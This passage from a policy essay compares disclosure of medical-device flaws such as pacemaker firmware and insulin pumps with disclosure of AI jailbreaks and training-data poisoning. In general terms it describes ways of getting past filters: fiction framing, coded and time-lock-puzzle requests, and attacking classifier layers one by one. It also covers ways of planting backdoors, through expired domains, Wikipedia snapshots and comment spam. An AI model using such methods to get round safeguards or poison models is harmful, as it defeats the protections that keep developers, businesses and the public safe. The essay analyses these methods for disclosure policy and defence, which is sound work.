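In June 2026, Anthropic disputed Pliny the Liberator's claims about Claude Fable 5. The next month, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld the method, fearing that it would lead to bans on models.

The fear was understandable, because the US government had cited a jailbreak in its June order placing export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. According to ITWeb Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and objected that a "narrow potential" jailbreak did not justify a recall. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on July 1, almost three weeks later.

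This was a far more drastic response than the FDA's usual advice to keep using a device. It also gives researchers a new reason to stay silent, since everyone could lose access to a model because of a report meant to improve it. But Pliny could not reliably prevent a ban by staying silent, because any other tester might report the same weakness to the government, as happened with Amazon's finding in June.

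Keeping the prompt off the internet stopped people from copying it. But when an announcement leaves out the method, the developer can't tell what to fix and outsiders can't check the claim. The finder should send the full method to the developer or a coordinator, so that withholding it from the public becomes an ordinary embargo. Finders who want credit can also publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the prompt's text. When they release the text later, anyone can confirm that it matches. The hash would prove that Pliny had the prompt in July, but not that the prompt worked.

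The UK's AI Security Institute has made similar announcements with more credibility. In July 2026 it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's work on jailbreaks, has reported success against every leading model his team tested. He also notes in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team works with most of the leading developers. These developers can examine the team's evidence and contradict it if it is wrong. Attackers learn very little from such announcements, because they already assume that a determined person can jailbreak any model.

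### The cryptography announcement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws were in the mathematics of the cryptography, not in the AI models, but the announcement shows how the two companies handle details they think are dangerous.

The two companies did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the joint statement that both companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They urged everyone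 to move to those standards faster.

The statement was partly an attempt to calm people after a confusing week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on Monday Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate speed-up in replacing older encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, with so few details available, people speculated that attackers could soon break into banks and much of the internet.

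The companies had good reasons to withhold the names of the algorithms. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and the names would tell a hostile government which algorithms to attack with its own models. Organizations could also act without the names, because the remedy was to adopt the new standards whichever algorithms were weak. That made the warning more useful than Radcliffe's first talk.

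Withholding the dates is harder to defend, because without them outsiders can't judge whether the companies reported promptly. The companies also waited until Saturday to explain that the secret weaknesses had nothing to do with Monday's attack. They should have said so on Wednesday, which would have prevented some of the confusion and revealed almost nothing to attackers.

Anthropic therefore published its methods in July, when no working system was at risk, and almost nothing in December, when many were. That policy is reasonable for cryptography but would justify too much secrecy about jailbreaks. A developer can often block a known jailbreak in days, so there is rarely a reason to hide its existence for months, let alone permanently through a nondisclosure agreement.

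### Why jailbreaks need a different kind of warning

Partial detail is much riskier to publish for a simple jailbreak than for most device flaws. When Halperin and colleagues explained that the defibrillator's radio had no encryption, a reader still needed equipment, skill and a position within centimeters of a patient to exploit it. A jailbreak may be a few lines of text that anyone can paste into a chat, and even a description can be enough to reproduce it. Anyone who hears that the librarians' chatbot reveals the murderer when asked for a school quiz knows the whole jailbreak.

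Some jailbreaks are closer to the defibrillator attack, because they take specialists months to develop and many attempts to run. A finder can describe these in general terms with less risk. The developer of a hosted model can also search its records for the technique and close the accounts of people who use it, though this doesn't stop those people from trying the jailbreak on an open-weight model.

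The people at risk are also harder to reach. Johnson & Johnson could write to the patients using its Animas pumps because they were the ones in danger. With a jailbreak, the user is often the attacker, and the victim may be a company whose network the attacker breaks into or a person who has never used the model. A letter to every user would mostly reach people who are in no danger and can do nothing about the problem, and it would also reach a few who want to learn the jailbreak.

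A developer should warn those who can prevent the harm, including other developers whose models may have the same weakness, businesses that have built products on the model and can add their own filters, and government bodies that deal with the danger. If a jailbreak has helped someone find a flaw in a particular program, the program's maker needs to hear about it at once, as it would if the person had found the flaw without the model's help.

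Device-style warnings suit attacks whose victims are the users themselves, such as hidden text on a web page that can hijack someone's AI agent and make it leak private messages. The developer usually has the user's email address and can recommend a specific precaution, such as disconnecting the agent from email until a fix is ready. The FDA's sample notice would need few changes for this purpose.

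### What to publish early

For jailbreaks, the finder or coordinator could release the information in stages.

| Part of the finding | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| That the jailbreak exists, and who has confirmed it | About a week after the report |
| Which models and versions it affects | At the same time, once their developers have the details |
| How severe it is | At the same time, as a provisional rating |
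| Whether there is a fix | At the same time, with an update after each retest |
| The general type of technique | After the fix has passed a retest on every affected hosted model |
| The working prompt | After the same retest, and only if misuse would do little harm |
| Dangerous answers, such as weapon instructions | Never |

From the first four parts, customers and governments can judge how worried to be, but attackers learn little they could use. Google's Project Zero already gives similar early notice of software flaws. Naming a vulnerable AI model should be even safer, because attackers already expect models to have jailbreaks but may not know that a piece of software has a flaw. The exception is a model whose developer has fallen behind the others, because naming it would direct attackers to the easiest target. But its customers also have the greatest need to know, so the delay should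 be no longer than it takes to warn the developer.

The severity rating matters because a government that hears only "universal jailbreak" has to guess how bad it is, and may suspend a model over a minor problem or ignore a serious one. The notice should describe in broad terms what the jailbreak helps people do, how often it works and what help other tools already offer, without including any of the model's answers.

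The fix status should make clear whether the developer has only blocked one wording of the attack or the model has passed a test with many. This follows the FDA's advice to explain whether a measure removes a risk or only reduces it. The developer can also state whether it has found any misuse, as long as it explains how it looked. For example, "We searched 60 days of records for this technique and close variations" is much more informative than "no known misuse".

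Even if the most dangerous prompts stay unpublished after a fix, other developers and vetted researchers need access to them. Otherwise, each company will have to discover the same weakness for itself. For less dangerous jailbreaks, publishing the prompt after the retest lets outsiders check the finding and the fix.

If attackers are already sharing a jailbreak, secrecy protects very little. The coordinator should immediately describe the technique to everyone who can block it, and publish enough for businesses to recognize it in their records. It still shouldn't reprint the prompt, since many people who could misuse it won't have seen it yet.

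## Fixing the flaw, and when fixes fail

A warning helps people most when it comes with a fix. But installing a fix on a pacemaker carries its own risk, which the patient and doctor have to weigh against the risk of an attack.

### The 2017 pacemaker update

On August 23, 2017, the FDA approved new firmware (the software embedded in a device's hardware) for pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, by then part of Abbott. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported 465,000 affected implants in the United States and no known harm to patients from the flaws.

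MedSec, the company behind the St. Jude dispute, had found the three weaknesses described in CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). A nearby attacker could get past the pacemaker's check on who was sending commands. The attacker could also drain the battery by repeatedly waking the radio, and on two older model lines could read patient information sent without encryption. The new firmware restricts the commands a pacemaker accepts by radio, protects against repeated waking and stops the unencrypted messages. An outside security firm verified that the update worked.

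The home monitor had received its January patch over its own connection, but this update required a clinic visit. Fox Business' *Abbott Releases New Software Updates to Protect Pacemakers From Hacking* reports that the doctor held a wand over the implant and that the installation took about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker ran in a backup mode that paced the heart at 67 beats a minute, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Clinics had to save the patient's settings beforehand and check afterwards that the pacemaker had kept them and left backup mode. Neither Abbott nor the FDA recommended replacing the implants.

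The FDA published failure rates from earlier firmware updates, and CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces them. The table shows how many failures those rates would produce across all 465,000 pacemakers.

| What goes wrong | Rate | Expected number in 465,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| The update is incomplete and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
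| The pacemaker loses diagnostic data | None reported | – |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

A doctor can usually correct the first two failures during the same visit. The fourth could kill a patient whose heart depends on the pacemaker, so CISA's notice advised clinics to consider updating these patients' devices where temporary pacing and a replacement were readily available.

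### What chance of attack would justify updating

Suppose the update prevents every attack, and an attack would do as much harm as a complete failure during the update. Updating is then worthwhile if the patient's chance of being attacked over the pacemaker's remaining life is more than 0.003 percent, or about 1 in 33,000. At that rate, there would be 14 attacks across all the patients.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the update stopped only half of the attacks, the chance of an attack would have to exceed 1 in 17,000 to justify updating. However, a pacemaker that fails in a prepared clinic is much less dangerous than one that fails at home. If the update stopped every attack and a failed update did a tenth as much harm as an attack, the threshold would be about 1 in 330,000, and two attacks among the 465,000 patients would be enough to justify updating everyone.

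Nobody knew the real chance of an attack. A rough statistical rule is that if an event hasn't happened in n cases, its rate is probably below 3 in n. For 465,000 pacemakers, that gives an upper limit of 1 in 155,000, which falls between the thresholds and so doesn't show which side of them the real chance was on. The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed an attack and that attacks strike at random, whereas attackers choose their victims. Dick Cheney, then the US vice president, had much more reason to worry than a retired teacher with the same implant. In 2007 he and his cardiologist had the wireless function of his defibrillator disabled because they were worried about assassination.

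The FDA and Abbott left doctors and patients to make the decision at the next regular visit, which seems right given such uncertain numbers. Waiting makes sense for an old pacemaker that will soon need replacing, because Abbott loaded the new firmware on every unit it made from August 28, 2017.

Many patients did wait. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* reports that doctors saw no pacing failures in the study where 25 percent of patients updated at their next visit. This is reassuring but weak evidence about complete failure, the rarest kind. By the same rule of three, it would take about 100,000 updates without a complete failure to show that the rate is below 0.003 percent. If a quarter of all 465,000 patients updated, three or four complete failures would be expected at that rate, and about 349,000 people would still have the old firmware.

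Abbott opened the recall on August 28, 2017, and the FDA's record shows it closed on July 8, 2020, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0031-2018*. Closing a recall means the company has made a reasonable effort to correct the product, though some patients may still lack the fix.

In April 2018 Abbott extended the update to its defibrillators, where the trade-off was harder to accept because a defibrillator might be unable to pace or shock the heart while in backup mode, RAPS reported. Some older models could not receive the update, so Abbott offered to switch off their radios, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, a review of FDA warnings. Switching off the radio prevents attacks over it but also ends home monitoring.

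Security protections can also malfunction years later. Doctors have described a woman whose Abbott defibrillator treated a burst of connections from its own home monitor as an attack and went into backup mode. In that mode it shocked any heart rhythm above 146 beats a minute, and her ordinary irregular rhythm sometimes ran faster than 150. Updates unrelated to security can cause problems too. FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* concerns a Boston Scientific update meant to deal with a battery problem. The update introduced new faults, and the company had to write another one to remove them.

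### CareLink, Conexus and MiniMed

Abbott had a trustworthy way to deliver its fix, but in 2018 Medtronic found that it did not. Its CareLink programmers for heart implants normally downloaded new software over the internet from a Medtronic network. They were supposed to use an encrypted connection, but did not check that it was still in place before downloading. An attacker who intercepted the download could have supplied false software to a machine that implants accept commands from.

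Billy Rios, the researcher from the Hospira case, and his colleague Jonathan Butts reported problems with the programmers in January 2017. They demonstrated an attack at the Black Hat conference in August 2018, when Medtronic still considered the risk low. That October, Medtronic disconnected about 34,000 programmers from the download network, and the FDA issued a warning. From then on, a company representative had to bring each update on a USB drive. Disconnecting the programmers closed the hole but made every future fix slower to deliver.

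The flaw in the next case, made public in March 2019, was in the implants themselves. Many Medtronic defibrillators used a radio protocol called Conexus, which neither encrypted messages nor checked who had sent them. Someone within radio range could read an implant's data or change its settings while its radio was active. Press reports put the number of affected devices as high as 750,000. Halperin and colleagues had found unencrypted messages in an older Medtronic defibrillator 11 years earlier, so the company had long had reason to look for this kind of flaw.

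Medtronic had no patch when the flaw became public. Updates for some models followed in 2020. Until then, patients relied on two fairly weak compensating controls. They could keep strangers' radio equipment away from them, which most people do anyway, and use only home monitors supplied by their doctor or Medtronic.

Medtronic could not adequately update its older MiniMed insulin pumps, according to the FDA. The pumps included models that Jay Radcliffe had named in 2011, and they still did not check who was sending commands. Rios, Butts and two colleagues reported the problem again. In August 2018 Medtronic told users of one pump to turn off its remote-control feature, but it kept the pumps in use. The researchers then wrote a phone app that could find a pump in range and give its wearer insulin or withhold it, and they showed the app to the FDA in June 2019. About a week later Medtronic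 recalled the pumps and offered replacements to some 4,000 US patients it had identified.

The timing suggests that the app made a difference, although the FDA and Medtronic were already discussing the flaw. If it did, the researchers applied pressure fairly responsibly, because they demonstrated the danger to a regulator that could order action and kept the app to themselves. It is still uncomfortable that it seems to have taken an app that could harm patients to get the pumps replaced, when the flaw had been known since 2011.

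Some owners did not want to give up these pumps. People with diabetes who build their own automatic dosing systems had sought them out, mainly because the missing check let a home-made controller send commands.

### Hospital equipment that stays unpatched

The patients who have an implant are known, so its manufacturer can at least write to them. Hospitals have thousands of devices from many manufacturers, and it is less clear who should do what. The FDA says that manufacturers are responsible for watching for new risks, that hospitals are responsible for securing their networks, and that both have to put protections in place. With responsibility split this way, a flaw can easily go unfixed.

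The best measured example of the harm from uninstalled patches comes from Britain. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through the National Health Service by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The National Audit Office found that the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England and about 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, 1 percent of the total. Hospitals disconnected other machines as a precaution. Most of the infected computers ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, so a patch was available for them but nobody had installed it.

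A 2023 review by the US health department reported that 96 percent of hospitals were running some software, including on medical devices, that was past the end of its support or had known vulnerabilities. The figure relies on hospitals' own answers, and one affected machine is enough for a hospital to be counted. Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for medical devices, reported in 2022 that 75 percent of more than 200,000 infusion pumps it had scanned had known security gaps. Its customers aren't a random sample, and attackers may find a known gap hard to reach on a well-run network. The British figure is smaller but more useful, because it counts machines that an attack hit.

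The delay has ordinary causes. A scanner may be in use all day, the hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before changing anything, and a small hospital may not be able to afford a replacement. A device may also work for 20 years while its operating system gets updates for only ten. In 2023 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes the FDA, recommended that manufacturers publish the date when support for a device will end. Publishing the date doesn't repair the device, but it lets hospitals know when it will become a legacy device and responsibility for it will be mainly theirs, so they can plan to replace or isolate it.

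### How developers patch a jailbreak

The developer of a hosted AI model doesn't have to get anyone to a clinic, and it usually has four options.

The developer can retrain the model to refuse. Engineers collect examples of the jailbreak, pair each with the refusal the model should have given, and train on the pairs. Developers now also use AI models to find new attacks to train against. OpenAI has one called GPT-Red, according to *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*. Jasmine Cui, an independent researcher quoted in the article, objects that such training gives the model a list of things not to do, and no list is complete. Retraining can also make the model refuse harmless requests or behave worse elsewhere, so the developer has to test the whole model again.

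Adding examples to a safety classifier is quicker and doesn't affect the model's other abilities. A developer can have another AI write hundreds of variations on the reported prompt, so that the classifier learns the general trick instead of one wording. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach. Given one example of each type of jailbreak, the best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of less similar ones by a factor of more than 15. Patches usually help less as attacks become less similar to the reported example.

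A classifier can also check the answer as the model writes it and cut the answer off partway through. This catches some attacks that disguise the question, because the answer has to be readable to be useful. In the library example, an output filter would check for the murderer's name, whether the reader asked for a quiz or a crossword.

Finally, the developer can close the accounts of people who repeatedly try to jailbreak the model. This hinders the trial and error that produces most jailbreaks, though it doesn't fix the flaw.

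Some jailbreaks have no good fix because attackers and defenders make the same requests. The jailbreak behind the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 amounted to asking the model to fix some code, as the security researcher Kate Moussouris confirmed in a post quoted by Willison (2026). A model that refused to do that would be useless to programmers. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak, which assumes that Anthropic could have done so without causing more harm than good.

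### What classifiers block, and what they cost

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on the inputs and outputs of an earlier Claude model, using 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that got through from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised the refusal rate for users' ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

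An attacker with a 4.4 percent success rate can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since someone who fails ten times with one trick will probably fail the eleventh time too. But account bans still matter even when the classifier is good, because they limit how often an attacker can retry.

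*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor in which a small classifier screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier relies partly on a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity and not just its words. The system used a fortieth of the computing of a single large classifier that checked everything, and it refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

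If a classifier wrongly refuses 0.05 percent of requests, a service with 10 million requests a day would wrongly refuse about 5,000 of them. If 100 of the day's requests were truly dangerous and the classifier caught them all, about 98 percent of the blocked requests would still be harmless. A developer therefore can't ban people over one blocked request, and has to look for a pattern or have somebody read the conversation.

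This is the same trade-off as with the pacemaker update, except that the patient who bears the risk of the update also gets its benefit. A classifier that refuses a biology student's request inconveniences the student to protect strangers, so the student has good reason to switch to a competitor with weaker protection. Developers therefore face commercial pressure to loosen their classifiers that Abbott did not face with its firmware.

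The company that built the system produced these results, and comparing them with other companies' figures is risky. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defenses, found that definitions, assumptions about the attacker and evaluation criteria vary too widely for fair comparison. Defenses also tend to look better in the paper that introduces them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) took 12 published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and tailored attacks to each one. Against most of the defenses, these attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. A patch that stops the reported prompt may do no better against an attacker who knows about it.

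### The Inception jailbreak, marked resolved

A jailbreak called Inception shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a patch worked. Security researcher David Kuszmar reported it to the CERT Coordination Center, which published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* on April 25, 2025. The jailbreak relied on fiction, and almost the same wording worked on eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Jacob Liddle found a second jailbreak that worked on seven of the eight.

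The coordinator notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. The first five had 50 days before publication, slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45, and X had only 17. According to the note, the jailbreaks are low in severity on their own, but the weakness is systemic, which makes misuse more likely.

The note says little about the repair. It reports that various vendors had made statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it prints only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek argued that this was a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its protections. DeepSeek's status for Inception is "Not Affected", although the same note lists DeepSeek among the affected products. The status of the other six companies is "Unknown". A business using one of these models could not tell from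 the note whether the problem was gone. CISA's notice about Abbott's pacemakers, by contrast, gave the version number of each fixed release and reported that an outside firm had checked the fix.

In July 2026, Kuszmar described his findings in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He reported that his exploits worked on nearly all the major models and called for slower deployment and more research, according to AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026). By then he and colleagues at CERT had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

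A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Kuszmar tried Inception on Claude again. He says exactly the same prompts worked and Anthropic did not answer when he reported it. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report on his claims, says he also links the failure to the Claude agents that had entered outside companies' systems. This link is weak because nobody had jailbroken the models in Irregular's tests.

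The main claim is more serious and would be easy to check, but so far it rests on Kuszmar's own test. Several explanations are possible. The original patch may never have worked. It may have worked on the Claude models of 2025 but been lost in a later model, since each new model is trained separately. Or Anthropic may have closed the report because it decided the answers weren't dangerous enough to block. Among the outputs Kuszmar describes, instructions for a Molotov cocktail are easy to find elsewhere. Advice on a plant to enrich uranium for weapons sounds much worse, but its danger depends on details that a general description can't convey.

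Each explanation would call for a different response, but the word "resolved" doesn't show which one applies. A developer that has accepted the risk should use a different word. Cattell and colleagues recommend reruns, which take almost no effort for a text prompt. If Kuszmar is right about the identical prompts, reruns would have caught the problem. Alternatively, Anthropic may have known about it and chosen not to act, in which case it should have told him.

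### Whether filters can ever be enough

Cryptographers have a more fundamental objection to relying on classifiers. A classifier has to be smaller and faster than the model it protects, or it would double the computation needed for every answer. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* explains how an attacker can exploit this difference by disguising a request as a puzzle that the model can solve but the classifier can't.

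A group led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley did this with a simple letter-substitution code. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok passed the coded requests on, and the models decoded and answered them. A better filter would catch that code, so the more important result is theoretical. It uses time-lock puzzles, which make a message look like random numbers until a computer has done a fixed amount of work, such as squaring a number many times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so there are no shortcuts. If a filter can run 1,000 steps and the model can run a million, a puzzle that takes 10,000 steps will get past the filter, and the model will still be able to solve it.

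Blocking anything that looks random would not be enough, because the researchers showed that an attacker can hide the puzzle in places where randomness is normal. They concluded that as long as a developer uses less computing power for safety than for capability, some jailbreak will exist, no matter which filter it uses or how much the technology improves.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that a hole exists, not that anyone can find and use it easily. To open a time-lock puzzle, a language model would have to carry out thousands of exact calculations. That is hard without a tool for running code, and a developer can monitor what goes into that tool. If the model then answers in plain language, an output filter can still catch the answer, though an attacker might ask for the answer to be encoded too. Greg Gluch, one of the theorists, says they started by asking whether people can align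 models from outside "without understanding how they work inside". A probe doesn't work entirely from outside, because it reads the model's internal activity. Once the model has decoded the request, the probe may be able to detect what the request is about without solving the puzzle itself.

Developers reply that layers of protection make attacks harder. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Both models could be broken, but fewer people have the time and skill to break the second. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, maintains that solid defense is possible, which by the same reasoning does not contradict the cryptographers.

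How much the layers add depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose a system has three layers, and a random attempt has a one in ten chance of passing each. If the attacker learns only that the whole attempt failed, it takes about 1,000 attempts to pass all three. If error messages or delays reveal which layer blocked the attempt, the attacker can get past the layers one at a time, in about 30 attempts. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study co-written by Gleave, tested an attack of this kind. A set of classifiers blocked every request in a collection of dangerous requests under ordinary attacks, but let through 71 percent when the researchers attacked the layers in turn. Developers can hide which layer blocked an attempt by always giving the same refusal after the same delay.

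For disclosure, the proof mainly means that a developer can't honestly claim to have fixed jailbreaks the way Abbott fixed its pacemakers' radio. It can still report, for example, that an attack that took an hour in March now takes a week, and an outside tester can check that. Whoever finds a jailbreak should therefore record how long it took and how much it cost, so the next tester has a baseline.

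### Open-weight models and legacy devices

The developer can't apply any of these patches to a copy of an open-weight model on somebody else's computer. The user can leave out the classifier, and there is no account for the developer to close. The refusals built into the model are also easy to remove. In 2023 researchers stripped them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with further training that cost less than $200.

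The comparison with legacy devices works best for businesses that use an open model honestly. Like a hospital with an old pump, such a business needs to know which version it has, whether that version has a known flaw, and what it can do in the meantime, such as putting its own classifier in front of the model or denying it access to customer records. The developer could help by publishing advisories for old versions and an end-of-support date, as the regulators' forum recommends for devices, but businesses would still do most of the work. At a discussion reported by the Institute for Security and Technology, Bob Lord argued that operators, rather than developers, bear most of the cost of fixing vulnerabilities in both open and closed models, and that the burden should shift back to manufacturers. That would be harder with open models because the developer often doesn't know who the operators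 are.

The closest medical parallel to users who want a model's safeguards gone is the group who preferred the flawed MiniMed pumps. Those pump users were taking a risk with their own bodies, but someone who strips the refusals from a model to get help with a weapon puts other people at risk. Medtronic could also offer to exchange its pumps, which eventually wear out, whereas a downloaded model lasts indefinitely and its owner can copy it in minutes.

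Since developers can't repair a released model, the most promising protection is to leave dangerous knowledge out of it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered material related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million words or word fragments, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. They did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. The method works less well for hacking, because attackers need mostly the same knowledge as programmers.

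This affects when disclosure is useful. A jailbreak report about a hosted model can lead to a patch at any time. For an open-weight model, a report is most valuable before release, while the developer can still retrain the model, add protections or decide not to publish it. Developers of open models would therefore gain more from inviting outside testers in for a few weeks before release than from opening a reporting address on release day. Later reports are still worth sending because they can warn businesses that use the model and help the developer with the next one, but they can't be relied on to lead to a fix.

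## Disclosing data poisoning

A jailbreak report names a model, so its developer can start testing at once. Someone who finds data poisoning may not be able to name a model, because they may have only a technique, a few hundred suspicious web pages or a file on a download site. In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, Dempsey and Grotto recommend applying ordinary vulnerability disclosure to attacks on AI, including data poisoning, but a technique, a set of web pages and a file each need a different kind of report.

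| What someone has found | Who can act on it | What the report needs |
|---|---|---|
| A method that could poison future models | Dataset maintainers and all developers | How the material gets in, how much it takes, and any defense |
| A dataset that contains poison | The maintainer, and every developer that trained on the dataset | The affected pages, the dataset version and the suspected trigger |
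| A released model with a backdoor | Its developer, or the hosting site if the uploader is the attacker | The exact version, the trigger, and success rates with and without it |

So far, most published work has been about methods.

### Expired web addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described two ways to poison real datasets. The first works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage their makers from distributing the pictures, so developers download them from the listed addresses, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the listed address.

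"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. The researchers also simulated an attack on their own copy, choosing images whose addresses an attacker could have bought for $1,000. Replacing 1,000 images made the trained model misidentify a chosen image 60 percent of the time.

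The other attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots that developers use for training. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot made before they do keeps it permanently. Because the snapshots followed a predictable schedule, an attacker could time edits to be included in them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could affect up to 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles, though Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably reduce the figure.

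The researchers demonstrated both risks without poisoning anything. For Wikipedia, they only studied records of past edits. For the image lists, they bought six expired domain names per dataset, served no pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the method, and found none.

The team notified the maintainers of all ten datasets it studied, as well as researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. For the image lists, it proposed publishing a hash of each original picture so that downloaders can discard any picture that has changed. Six datasets added hashes. The team also wrote a hash-checking option for the tool that made about three-quarters of the download requests the team had recorded. For Wikipedia, it suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot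 until editors had time to undo vandalism. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper does not report that Wikipedia changed its procedure.

This was a careful disclosure, with a named recipient and a ready-made fix for each image list. However, the paper describes the situation in May 2024, when it was last revised, and there are reasons to doubt that the fix protects most downloads today. The hash check is optional, and three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. The check also discards a lot of data. Of 2.9 million pictures still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes in 2023, so the check would have discarded 62 percent of them, mostly, it seems, because websites had resized or re-saved them.

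### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much poisoned data an attacker needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and trained each configuration three times.

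Poisoning the training data with 250 documents worked at every model size, though 100 were not enough. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest model, that would have meant 260 million tokens (words or word fragments). The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the total. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage when developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, where a hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference to the attack.

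The study has important limits. Its backdoor produced gibberish, which is easy to measure but not very dangerous, and Anthropic acknowledges that larger models or more harmful behavior might not follow the same pattern. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean data, a similar backdoor slowly weakened. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) later found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far along its training is, so 250 is unlikely to be a universal constant.

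Souly and colleagues knew that publishing their findings might encourage attackers, and they withheld their code and data. They argued that publication would help defenders more, because an attacker has to poison the data first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Anthropic added that an attacker's main difficulty was getting material into the training data, not producing enough of it.

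Publishing seems right here, because the finding concerned every developer and there was no patch to wait for, so an embargo would have had no natural end. But the reasoning is more convincing for future models than for existing ones, because a developer that discovers poisoned data after training may have to retrain the model. Getting material into the training data also turned out to be easier than the argument implied.

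### Getting in, and surviving

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections as a route for poisoning training data. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use, and replaced comments in the saved copies without changing the live websites. Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of the pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9 percent survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those were on pages that passed the usual quality filters. Poison aimed at a random page therefore has about a 0.13 percent chance (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) of reaching the training data.

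At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage a spam campaign of that size. Planting text in online advertisements did not work because the advertisements' content never reached the plain text that models train on.

Until October 2026, researchers did not know whether a dangerous backdoor could survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1 percent of the text used to train three small models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor still made the agents download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared.

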